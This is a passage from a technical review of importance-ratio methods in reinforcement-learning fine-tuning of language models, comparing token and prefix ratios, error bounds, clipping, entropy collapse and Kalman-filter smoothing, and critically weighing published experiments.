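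*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the surrogate as a linear approximation of the expected reward around the sampling policy. Zheng, Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion by writing each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and dropping all products of the small quantities:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t.$$

Differentiating the right-hand side gives the gradient with token ratios. This gradient equals the true gradient when the two policies are identical, so the token ratio is a sound choice when drift is small.

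The longer the response, the smaller the drift per token must be for the approximation to hold. If 100 tokens have each become 1% more likely, the product of their ratios is 2.70 and the approximation gives 2. For 1,000 such tokens, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. In real responses, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so their ratios partly cancel, but the total drift over the response must still be small.

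Experiments by Zheng and colleagues on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fit this account. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method they tried. With several updates per batch, stable training also needed clipping and routing replay, which both limit drift. Clipping and replay could stabilise training for other reasons, so this isn't a direct test of the approximation.

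### How quickly the product becomes noisy

Suppose the log token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each ratio averages 1. The log ratios then have a mean of $-\sigma^2/2$, and the log of the product over $T$ tokens is normal with mean $-T\sigma^2/2$ and variance $T\sigma^2$. The product still averages 1, but its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_{1:T}) = e^{T\sigma^2} - 1.$$

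If $\sigma = 0.05$, most tokens have changed in probability by 5% or less, and the KL divergence in this model is $\sigma^2/2 = 0.00125$ per token. This is within the range that Ma and colleagues measured for engine mismatch, so differences in software can cause about this much noise even without staleness.

Effective sample size expresses the damage as a number of responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses it as a diagnostic for language-model training. For weights $w_i$ it is

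$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four responses with equal weights count as four. If one has a weight of 9 and the others have 1, the four count as 1.7. For a large batch whose weights average 1, the effective share of the batch is $1/(1 + \text{variance})$, which here equals $e^{-T\sigma^2}$:

| Tokens | Variance of the product | Effective sample size | Median product | Share of responses that carry half the weight |
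|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 78% | 0.88 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 8% | 0.29 | 6% |
| 4,000 | 22,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 0.08% |

At 4,000 tokens, the typical response has an importance weight below 0.01, and fewer than one response in a thousand account for half of the total weight. Most batches of 512 contain none of these high-weight responses, so the estimated gradient is usually far too small. When a batch does contain one, that response almost entirely determines the update. Collecting more data would not solve the problem, because 20,000 responses of this length would be about as informative as one from the current policy.

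Li and Liu (2025) give the general rate. If $\chi^2$ is the variance of a single token ratio, the variance of the product over $T$ tokens can grow as $(1 + \chi^2)^T$. Since $\chi^2$ is close to $\sigma^2$, halving the noise per token, $\sigma$, allows responses four times as long before the same problem appears, but the growth is still exponential.

Real token ratios are not independent, but if they are exact, the next ratio averages 1 whatever the preceding text. Their product therefore also averages 1 under any kind of dependence. If the variance of the next ratio is also the same after every prefix, the figures in the table hold even without independence.

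However, that variance usually varies between responses, because the policies differ more on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of the responses have a standard deviation of 0.07 per token and the other half 0.01, so the average variance per token is still 0.0025. At 1,000 tokens, the variance of the product rises from 11 to 67, and the effective sample size falls from 8% to 1.5%. Dependence can also reduce the variance of the product if the policies tend to assign similar probabilities after a prefix whose ratio is already large.

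Ratios don't obey the constraint when their denominator uses the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of the engine's. The errors can then keep the same sign over many tokens. If the correlation between log ratios is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of their sum is three times what it would be without correlation, and the effective sample size at 1,000 tokens is 0.06%.

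Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, measured the growth while training Qwen3-4B. At three points in the run, the standard deviation of the log prefix ratio rose in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, as it would for independent tokens. This supports the simple model for typical responses. But the variance of the product depends mostly on rare, extreme responses, which are hard to infer from the standard deviation of the logs.

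### How wrong can the token ratio be?

The alternative is to keep the token ratio and limit its error. For a single response, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the distance between the gradient with the full product and the gradient with token ratios by

$$|A|\,(e^{D} - 1) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big\|, \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\log r_t|.$$

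With $\sigma = 0.05$, $D$ grows by about 0.04 per token, so $e^D - 1$ passes 1 after 17 tokens and exceeds $10^{17}$ at 1,000. The bound is loose because $D$ adds absolute values, so rising and falling ratios cannot cancel.

Other bounds concern the objective, averaged over all responses. The error at token $t$ comes from two shifts multiplied together. One is the change in the next-token choice, and the other is the change in which prefixes occur. Total variation distance measures both on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest such distance between the two policies' next-token distributions at position $t$, over all prefixes. The prefix distributions can then differ by at most the sum of the earlier $\varepsilon_u$. Adding up the products over all positions, Hu, Zhang and colleagues obtain

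$$|J - L| \;\le\; 4A_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \sum_{u<t} \varepsilon_u \;\le\; A_{\max}\, T^2\, \bar\kappa,$$

where $J$ is the true expected reward, $L$ the surrogate and $A_{\max}$ the largest possible advantage. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The quantity $\bar\kappa$ is a mean KL divergence, but only over positions. At each position it takes the worst prefix.

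For rewards between 0 and 1, $A_{\max}$ is at most 1. With $T = 4{,}000$ and $\bar\kappa = 0.0001$, the bound is $4{,}000^2 \times 0.0001 = 1{,}600$. This is vacuous because the expected reward also lies between 0 and 1, so an update that improves the surrogate could still reduce the expected reward to 0 without violating the bound. At the same divergence, the bound falls to 1 for responses of 100 tokens. For responses of 4,000 tokens, the divergence would have to be about 0.00000006 for the bound to equal 1.

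Much of this looseness comes from adding up the shift in prefixes without limit. With a KL divergence of 0.0001, each token can add up to 0.007, so the sum passes 1 after about 140 tokens, although no two distributions can be further apart than 1. By token 4,000 the sum is 28. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive several bounds that avoid this. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, they obtain:

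| Bound | How it limits the shift in prefixes | Growth with length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Sum of the shifts at earlier tokens | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Coupling | The same sum, but never above 1 | $T$ for long responses | 113.8 |
| Pinsker-marginal | Square root of the KL divergence accumulated so far | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, from KL | KL divergence of the whole response, here 0.01 | $T$ | 8.2 |
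| Mixed, from total variation | Total variation of the whole response, here 0.05 | $T$ | 4.1 |

KL divergences add along a response, so the Pinsker-marginal bound limits the total variation between prefixes at position $t$ to $\sqrt{(t-1) \times 0.0001/2}$, which reaches only 0.45 by the end. The mixed bounds are tighter when the policies agree on most tokens. In the example, the whole response has a KL divergence of 0.01, but it would be 0.41 if all 4,096 tokens had the maximum per-token divergence. The lowest value also assumes a total variation of 0.005 per token, which is less than Pinsker's inequality would allow.

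These bounds improve on the classical one by a factor of up to 409, but every value in the table is still above the maximum reward. Li, Liu and colleagues describe their guarantee as non-vacuous, which is true for small enough drift but not in their numerical example. The divergence would have to be 35 times smaller to bring the Pinsker-marginal bound down to 1 at this length. Even a bound of 1 wouldn't guarantee progress, because the bound must be smaller than the improvement the surrogate predicts, and a single update seldom raises the expected reward by more than a small fraction.

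The bounds also depend on the largest divergence after any prefix the model could reach, and a low average doesn't limit that maximum. If the policies differ only after one very rare prefix, the average is almost zero, but the maximum can be 1 or more. The paper therefore uses the bounds to motivate masking whole responses, and in one experiment it sets a limit of 0.05 on the KL divergence of any token. At that limit, with the other figures unchanged, the mixed KL bound is about 180, so the guarantee can't explain why the masked run was stable.

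Hu, Zhang and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the worst prefix with an average over text from the sampling policy, which is much closer to what a trainer can measure. However, this version loses one of the two small factors. With a KL divergence of 0.0001 at all 4,000 positions, it gives about 2,400, higher than the 1,600 above.

The token ratio's actual error may be far smaller than the bound, so a vacuous bound isn't evidence that the ratio fails. Li and Liu argue that the ratio's bias is tolerable when all of the drift comes from parameter updates, which clipping can restrain. They consider it dangerous when much of the drift comes from engine mismatch or changes in expert routing. The VeXact experiments support the concern about engine mismatch, but they don't show how much of the damage came from the missing prefix correction.

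### The cumulative-token method

In May 2026, Zhang, Ye and colleagues proposed using the prefix ratio after all, in a method called CTPO (cumulative token policy optimization). It adapts per-decision importance sampling, an older idea from reinforcement learning that leaves out the ratios of actions taken after the current one.

The paper proves the theorem above, that the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient when $A_t$ is the true advantage of each token. It also proves that the prefix ratio has a strictly lower variance than the full product whenever the policies still differ on later tokens. The later ratios average 1, so they contribute only noise. In the normal model with $\sigma = 0.05$, the weight of the 1,000th token in a 4,000-token response has a variance of 11 with the prefix ratio and 22,000 with the full product. The reduction shrinks towards the end of the response and is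 zero for the last token.

To make the product usable, CTPO widens the clipping range along the response. A token keeps its gradient while its prefix ratio lies between

$$e^{-0.025\sqrt{t}} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{0.05\sqrt{t}},$$

which matches the growth in the standard deviation of the log ratio. The range runs from 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token, from 0.45 to 4.9 at the 1,000th, and from 0.21 to 24 at the 4,000th. In the measurements on Qwen3-4B, a fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones, while the widening range clipped 5–10% at all positions.

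CTPO keeps PPO's one-sided rule, so a token from a bad response still enters the gradient at full weight if its prefix has become much more likely. CTPO as trained is also not the unbiased estimator in its theorem, because clipping and the choice of advantage both introduce bias. Like GRPO, it gives every token the normalised final score of its response, whereas the proof assumes an advantage for each token. In the two-token example, this is the difference between 0.105 and 0.126.

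They tested it on mathematics problems that the model could solve with the help of Python code, in responses of up to 8,000 tokens. GRPO and GSPO, which gives every token the geometric mean of the response's ratios, served as baselines. Scores are average accuracy on four competition benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO, fixed clipping range | not reported | 55.7% |
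| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

On the larger model, the prefix ratio with a fixed clipping range scored only 0.2 points higher than GSPO. The widening range added another 3.1 points, about three-quarters of which came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems. GRPO scored 3.5 points higher than CTPO on one of the four benchmarks. The experiment gives reasonable support for the complete recipe, but little evidence that the prefix ratio caused the improvement.

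The prefix ratio did worse than the token ratio in a test by Lei and colleagues on much staler data. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on responses of up to 20,480 tokens, generated 64 to 79 updates earlier, and capped every weight at 5. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 52.7% with the prefix ratio and 56.6% with the token ratio. Their own method, MinPRO, which multiplies the token ratio by the smallest ratio of any earlier token, reached 58.3%.

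They attribute the poor result to extreme values near the end of long responses. In the normal model, a fixed cap makes this worse. Most prefix ratios shrink towards zero as the response goes on, and the average stays at 1 only because of a few enormous ones, which the cap cuts to 5. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the average capped weight is 0.77 at the 1,000th token, 0.23 at the 4,000th and 0.03 at the 10,000th. Training then relies mostly on the opening of a long response, and the final steps of the reasoning, where the answer appears, have almost no influence.

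## Why are token ratios noisy, and how does the noise upset training?

Most methods use the token ratio instead of the prefix ratio, because a product of thousands of ratios varies too much. Many papers also call single-token ratios noisy, though not all in the same sense.

### Sampling variance and measurement error

For a given text and two sets of weights, each token's ratio is fixed, and the trainer computes it exactly apart from engine mismatch. The ratio varies from token to token within a response because sampling picks tokens at random and training has raised the probability of some tokens and lowered that of others.

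In the earlier two-action example, the ratio is 0.78 for action A and 3 for action B, so the samples A, A, B, A have ratios 0.78, 0.78, 3 and 0.78. The 3 is the correct weight for B, even though it looks like a spike, and moving it towards its neighbours would bring back much of the error the ratio is meant to remove. Some alternation is also unavoidable, because the ratios at every position average 1 under the sampling policy. If one possible token has a ratio above 1, another must have a ratio below 1.

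Sampling more responses reduces sampling variance. Capping the ratios also reduces it but adds some bias. Measurement error, by contrast, means the ratio itself is wrong, for example because rounding changed a probability. More precise arithmetic or matching the inference and training engines reduces this error at its source. Averaging over neighbouring tokens can also help if the true ratio changes slowly along the text, as a Kalman filter for ratios assumes.

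A ratio can be exact as a weight and still be a poor measure of drift. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r_t - 1|\,\big],$$

averaged over tokens from the sampling policy. Clipping looks at only one of those tokens. In the two-action example the distance is 0.2, but a sample of A suggests 0.11 and a sample of B suggests 1.

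### Measurements on Qwen3-4B

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization*, recorded the raw ratios of 960 responses at step 100 of a GRPO run on mathematics problems. The trainer made four updates per batch, and they left out the first portion of each batch as on-policy, so the policy had changed at most three times since sampling. They sorted tokens by whether the ratio was above 1, below 1 or exactly 1:

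| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens above 1, below 1, exactly 1 | 25%, 22%, 53% |
| Average run above 1 | 1.64 tokens |
| Average run below 1 | 1.57 tokens |
| Average run at exactly 1 | 3.53 tokens |
| Positions where the state changes | 43% |
| Variance over the whole response | 0.19 |
| Variance within 50-token windows | 0.15 |
| Share of energy at low frequencies | 12% |

Tokens with a ratio of exactly 1 are probably ones the model was almost certain of, since rounding can erase a small change in a probability near 1.

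A variance of 0.19 is large after three updates. Tokens with ratios within PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 can contribute only about 0.02 of it, so nearly all of the variance must come from tokens outside those limits. Clipping removed the gradient of only about 0.15% of tokens in the GRPO run, so a few extreme ratios probably account for most of the variance.

He and colleagues expected neighbouring tokens to drift together, because they usually belong to the same step of reasoning, and they describe the short runs as a structural inconsistency. But the ratios are less erratic than they would be if the same mix of states came in random order. The state would then change at 61% of positions, and runs above 1 would average 1.33 tokens. The observed ratios have some local structure, though stretches of near-certain text could produce it without any shared drift. The low-frequency share is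 harder to interpret, because for random fluctuations it would equal the fraction of frequencies that count as low.

Ratios other than 1 were also more common late in the response. Position itself could be the cause, but only long responses have late tokens, and long responses may differ from short ones throughout.

He and colleagues infer that the rapid alternation distorts the updates of neighbouring tokens and eventually causes collapse. Their GRPO run did fail after about 200 steps, but the measurements come from one moment of one run and don't show whether the alternation, the few extreme ratios or the drift itself caused the failure.

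### Why rare tokens have noisier ratios

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) works out what a small update does to the ratio. If the update changes the logit of token $j$ by $\Delta_j$, then for a sampled token with probability $\pi$,

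$$r \approx 1 + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{sampled}} - \sum_{j \ne \text{sampled}} \pi_j \Delta_j .$$

The probabilities in the last sum add up to $1-\pi$, so both terms shrink as the token becomes more certain. Suppose that the changes in the logits are independent, with mean zero and the same variance. The variance of the ratio is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \kappa^2 (1-\pi)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ measures the size of the update. The constant also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens, but this changes the variance by a factor of two at most.

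The paper tested the formula on 54,173 tokens in 20 groups. The best fit was $0.005\,(1-\pi)^{1.90}$, with an uncertainty of 0.14 on the exponent, so the data agree with the predicted square. The fitted curve gives the standard deviations below. The last column follows from the fact that no probability can exceed 1:

| Probability at sampling | Standard deviation of the ratio | Highest possible ratio |
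|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.070 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0009 | 1.01 |

The formula mainly explains why the ratios of near-certain tokens vary so little. It predicts almost the same spread for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.0001, so it can't account for the extreme ratios. Extreme ratios require large changes, or repeated changes in the same direction, and the formula assumes a single small random step. The ceiling on the ratio explains why extreme ratios occur only among rare tokens. If a token's probability started above 0.83, its ratio can never exceed PPO's upper limit of 1.2, however much training reinforces the token.

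The largest variance on the fitted curve, 0.005, is also far below the 0.19 that He and colleagues measured. The two runs used different models and settings, and a few extreme tokens can greatly change the variance, so neither figure can be used to reliably predict the variance in other training runs.

Engine mismatch adds measurement error to the same tokens. When a token's probability is tiny, even a small absolute error is a large relative error, which distorts the ratio. Qi and colleagues found that, with identical weights in both engines, the ratios of rare tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base were highly volatile, while the total variation between the engines was much steadier.

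This makes the ratio an uneven basis for a trust region. In an example from the same paper, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. Another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the total, but its ratio is 0.81, which is within the limits.

### How clipping shifts the update towards common tokens

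When the policies are close, rare tokens have the most influence on each update. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi$, which is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that, on mathematics problems, the gradient from only the tokens with probabilities below 0.2 had about four times the norm of the full gradient, while the gradient from only those above 0.8 had half the norm of the full gradient.

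Clipping weakens this influence as drift grows. If the ratios are normally distributed and follow the variance formula, then with $\kappa = 0.05$ almost none lie outside 0.8 to 1.2, whether the token's probability is 0.1 or 0.9. With $\kappa = 0.3$, 46% of the ratios for tokens with probability 0.1 lie outside that range, but still almost none for tokens with probability 0.9. Clipping then removes the gradient from many of the rare tokens but almost none of the common ones.

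In the paper, such a shift occurred during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. When training was nearly on-policy, rare tokens had much larger gradients than common ones. With more drift, clipping removed most of the rare tokens' contribution, leaving common tokens with the larger gradients.

The accompanying theory is less convincing. It assumes that a token's advantage is proportional to how far its ratio has moved, with a factor $\mu$. For normally distributed ratios and limits of $1 \pm \varepsilon$, the average contribution of a token with probability $\pi$ is then

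$$\frac{\mu}{\kappa}\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x^2\, \phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\kappa(1-\pi)}\right) dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If $\mu$ is the same for all tokens, this quantity is larger for rarer tokens at every level of drift. Clipping narrows the gap but never reverses it. The reversal in the measurements must therefore have another cause as well, perhaps that common tokens are far more numerous.

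The shift could explain why two opposite recipes have both worked. One reduces the gradients of rare tokens and was originally tested with 2 updates per batch. The other trains only on the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain and was originally tested with 16. The paper tested both recipes with both numbers of updates. On mathematics, moving from 2 to 16 updates cut the first recipe's accuracy from 33.4% to 26.5%, while the second's hardly changed, from 35.4% to 35.0%. But on questions about tables, the two lost nearly the same amount, 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The runs with 16 updates also used smaller mini-batches, so the number of updates was not the only difference.

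### What a delay does to training

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of drift by holding rollouts in a buffer before training on them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, GSPO (which clips whole responses) and CISPO (which caps the token ratio but keeps every token's gradient). Each training step contained 16 updates, so a delay of two steps made the data 32 to 47 updates old instead of 0 to 15.

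With the delay, GRPO and GSPO had much lower rewards, which swung up and down along with the entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. CISPO collapsed with and without the delay. Its reward dropped abruptly and its entropy rose very sharply.

The test scores look quite different. They give average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | No added delay | Two steps | Four steps |
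|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| GSPO | 59.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| CISPO | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.6% |

CISPO lost the least accuracy even though it was the method that collapsed. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so a model that learns well and then fails still gets a high score.

Only the delay changed within each method, so the experiment shows that older data harmed GRPO and GSPO. It can't isolate noisy ratios as the cause, because a longer delay also increases the bias from ignoring the prefix and pushes more tokens outside the clipping range, where they no longer contribute to learning.

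### Gradient variance

*Stable Asynchrony* relates the noise in the gradient to the effective sample size:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{n_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient from one response and $\hat g$ the weighted average. The approximation holds when the weights are only weakly related to the gradients. A batch of 512 responses with an effective share of 8% gives a gradient as noisy as one from 41 responses.

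Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on data up to 10 updates old, weighting each response by the full product of its token ratios, capped at 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the sampling and current policies jumped and the reward collapsed. The variance explanation predicts this order, but effective sample size also measures how far the policies have separated, so it would probably fall early whatever caused the collapse.

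As a remedy, the paper lowered the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective share and chose a baseline that minimises the variance. Training then remained stable with data up to 128 updates old. This is stronger evidence that noise destabilises training than the order of events is, although smaller steps reduce drift as well as the effect of noise.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* shows how much a few tokens can matter. In one test, the norm of the GRPO gradient was about 200 times as large without clipping. Only methods that multiply by the ratio can collapse this way, because the extra variance that Zhang and colleagues describe comes from that multiplication.

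### Large ratios and bad responses

PPO's clipping rule puts no upper limit on the weight of a token from a bad response if that token has become more likely since sampling. The rule alone doesn't establish how often such tokens start a collapse.

Low token probability, a different danger that *BAPO* (2025) proposes, can't by itself make gradients explode at the logits, though its effect on the model's parameters is harder to predict. The paper suggests that bad tokens with probabilities near zero may cause an explosion because their log-probabilities tend to minus infinity. But the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is bounded, and with the ratio as a weight, it shrinks as the token's probability falls.

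Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) located the harmful updates experimentally in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,024 updates on each set of rollouts. With ratios clipped at 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but levelled off early because more and more tokens lost their gradient. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio of tokens from bad responses fell sharply, which means training had pushed those tokens' probabilities far below their original values.

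They then looked for trigger tokens, those in bad responses whose ratio had fallen below a tiny threshold such as 0.0001, and masked different parts of the affected responses:

| Tokens masked in bad responses | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Trigger tokens only | Collapse |
| Later tokens, except further triggers | Stable |
| All later tokens | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

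The triggers themselves did little damage, which makes sense because their tiny ratios almost cancel their gradients. The harm came from the tokens after them. If the current policy would almost never produce a token, it would also almost never write the text that follows, but the token ratio doesn't correct for this, so training continues on that text at ordinary strength. This missing prefix correction can cause trouble even when the later tokens' own ratios look normal.

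The masking results could have other explanations. The later tokens included any with very large ratios, which the upper limit of 5 doesn't restrain in bad responses. Also, none of the five runs masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from bad responses, so part of the benefit may come from training less on failures in general.

### Entropy failure

Runs can also fail because the model's choices become too random or too narrow. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, calculate how one update changes the other tokens' probabilities. For a sampled token with probability $p_s$ and another token with probability $p_i$, a small step of size $\eta$ on the logits gives

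$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta A\, p_i \left( C - p_s - p_i \right), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then $C = 0.46$. Rewarding the rarest token lowers the probability of the most likely one, since 0.46 − 0.1 − 0.6 is negative, and raises the probability of the middle one, since 0.46 − 0.1 − 0.3 is positive. The distribution becomes flatter and its entropy rises.

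They call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least $C$ and a valley if it is lower. To test the prediction, they trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics with only one kind of token at a time:

| Advantage | Token | Effect on entropy | Result of training on this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Peak | Falls | Stable, but stops improving early |
| Positive | Valley | Rises | Collapse into random text |
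| Negative | Peak | Rises | Collapse into random text |
| Negative | Valley | Falls | Improves at first, then collapses into repetitive text |

Clipping can therefore cause entropy problems by removing some groups of tokens more than others. A separate test on questions that require searching used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a tighter lower clipping limit. This removed more of the bad-response tokens that had drifted furthest, which should have helped if drift were the only problem. Training still collapsed, and entropy did not fall. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that many of the removed tokens were valleys, and lowering the probability of valleys keeps entropy down.

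Both kinds of failure occur in ordinary runs. Entropy fell almost to zero early in He and colleagues' GRPO run, long before the reward declined, whereas it exploded under CISPO in Lei and colleagues' experiments. The single-group experiments show that the choice of tokens can cause either failure, but not how often noisy ratios are responsible for that choice in normal training.

### Feedback from bad updates to more drift

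Drift from stale data can also compound, because each poor update adds to the drift that distorts the next. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for this feedback by measuring the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way.

In synchronous training of Qwen3-1.7B, the similarity stayed close to zero. With older data it became large and unstable before the reward fell:

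| Age of the data, in updates | Similarity starts to rise | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays near zero | None |
| 8 | About step 180 | About step 220 |
| 16 | About step 80 | About step 150 |
| 32 | Large swings | About step 130 |

Alignment matters because steps in the same direction add up. Sixteen equal steps move the weights sixteen step lengths from the start if they are aligned, but only four if they are at right angles to one another. To first order, the log ratios grow in proportion to that distance, so their variance would be roughly sixteen times as large when the steps are aligned.

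Xu and colleagues argue that the lag causes the alignment. An update computed from old data doesn't account for the steps taken since, so it tends to repeat them. When they shrank the part of each gradient that was parallel to the previous one, and skipped the update if the two were too similar, training remained stable even with very old data. This is evidence that alignment contributes to instability, although the method also makes the updates smaller overall.

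Their measurements are hard to explain if sampling variance is the main cause of collapse, because independent noise would make gradients from different batches less alike, not more. If lag gives successive updates a shared error, reducing the variance of the ratios won't remove that error.

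## Does a Kalman filter over the tokens help?

He et al. observed that token ratios alternate rapidly and concluded that each ratio should draw on the tokens before it. Their method, KPO (February 2026), smooths the ratios along a response with a Kalman filter, a standard way to track a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and trains on the smoothed values. KPO did better than GRPO and GSPO in their experiments. With their settings, though, the filter amounts to a moving average over about 1,000 tokens. Its output is so close to 1 that it hardly acts as a weight, and any benefit probably comes from something else.

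### A model of slow drift

KPO works with the log ratio $z_t = \log r_t$, so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large changes. It treats $z_t$ as the sum of a drift $\rho_t$, which changes slowly along the response, and independent noise:

$$\rho_t = \rho_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad z_t = \rho_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The drift changes by a small random step $\eta_t$ with variance $Q$ at every token, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $V$. Because the steps are small, the model builds in the expectation that neighbouring tokens have similar drift.

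The filter carries two numbers along the response: an estimate $\hat\rho$ of the drift and a variance $P$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. At each token it first predicts. The drift is as likely to rise as to fall, so the estimate stays the same, but the uncertainty grows to

$$P_t^- = P_{t-1} + Q.$$

It then computes the gain, which is the fraction of any surprise that it will accept:

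$$K_t = \frac{P_t^-}{P_t^- + V}.$$

Finally, it moves the estimate towards the new measurement and lowers the uncertainty:

$$\hat\rho_t = \hat\rho_{t-1} + K_t\,(z_t - \hat\rho_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = (1 - K_t)\,P_t^-.$$

The filtered ratio $\tilde r_t = e^{\hat\rho_t}$ replaces the token ratio in the PPO objective, both as the weight and in the test for clipping. The filter is causal, meaning that each estimate uses only the current token and earlier ones.

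In most uses of a Kalman filter, the noise comes from an imperfect instrument, such as a radar. Here the trainer computes each ratio almost exactly, so the "noise" is mostly the part of the policy's change that is specific to one token. Filtering discards that part on the assumption that only the drift shared across tokens matters.

### Five tokens by hand

Take $Q = 0.01$ and $V = 1$, the weakest smoothing that He and colleagues tested. Let the estimate start at 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, and the variance at 0.1. Four of the raw ratios below are within 5% of 1, and the third is a spike:

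| Token | Raw ratio | Log ratio | Gain | Filtered log ratio | Filtered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.098 | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.099 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 1.113 |
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 1.096 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 1.091 |

At the first token, the uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.11, so the gain is 0.11/1.11 = 0.099 and the estimate moves by 0.099 × 0.049 = 0.005. At the third token, the log ratio is 1.10 above the estimate. The filter moves the estimate by about a tenth of that difference, which cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.11.

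However, the filter carries part of the spike over to later tokens, so the fourth token's filtered ratio is 1.10 even though that token has become less likely since sampling. If the third token's ratio of 3 was an error, the filter has removed most of it. If 3 was the correct weight, the third token now has too little weight and the next two have too much.

### A moving average with a fixed memory

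The gain depends on $Q$, $V$ and the starting variance, but not on the ratios. A spike in the ratios therefore doesn't lower the gain, and a developer could compute every gain before seeing the response.

The gain also settles to a constant. In the steady state, each measurement removes as much uncertainty as each step of the drift adds, so $K P^- = Q$. Rearranging the gain formula gives $P^- = KV/(1-K)$. With $q = Q/V$, substitution leads to

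$$K^2 + qK - q = 0, \qquad K = \frac{\sqrt{q^2 + 4q} - q}{2} \approx \sqrt{q} \ \text{ for small } q.$$

*K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) applies the same filter to rewards and gives a formula for its steady-state variance. Dividing that variance by $V$ gives the same gain.

With a constant gain, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} K(1-K)^j\, z_{t-j},$$

where $j$ counts back from the current token. This is an exponential moving average, in which a token's influence fades by the same fraction at every step. KPO's filtered ratio is therefore a weighted geometric mean of recent token ratios. The paper tested three values of $Q/V$, from which the other columns below are calculated:

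| $Q/V$ | Steady gain | Memory, in tokens | Variance left from white noise of variance 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | about 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | about 100 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | about 10 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that the ratios are white noise, meaning that each is independent of the others. An exponential average multiplies the variance of such noise by $K/(2-K)$.

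The filter averages the log ratios, while the prefix ratio that Zhang and colleagues use adds them up. If 1,000 tokens have each become 1% more likely, the prefix ratio is about 21,000, but the filtered ratio is 1.006 with a gain of 0.001 and a starting log-ratio estimate of 0.

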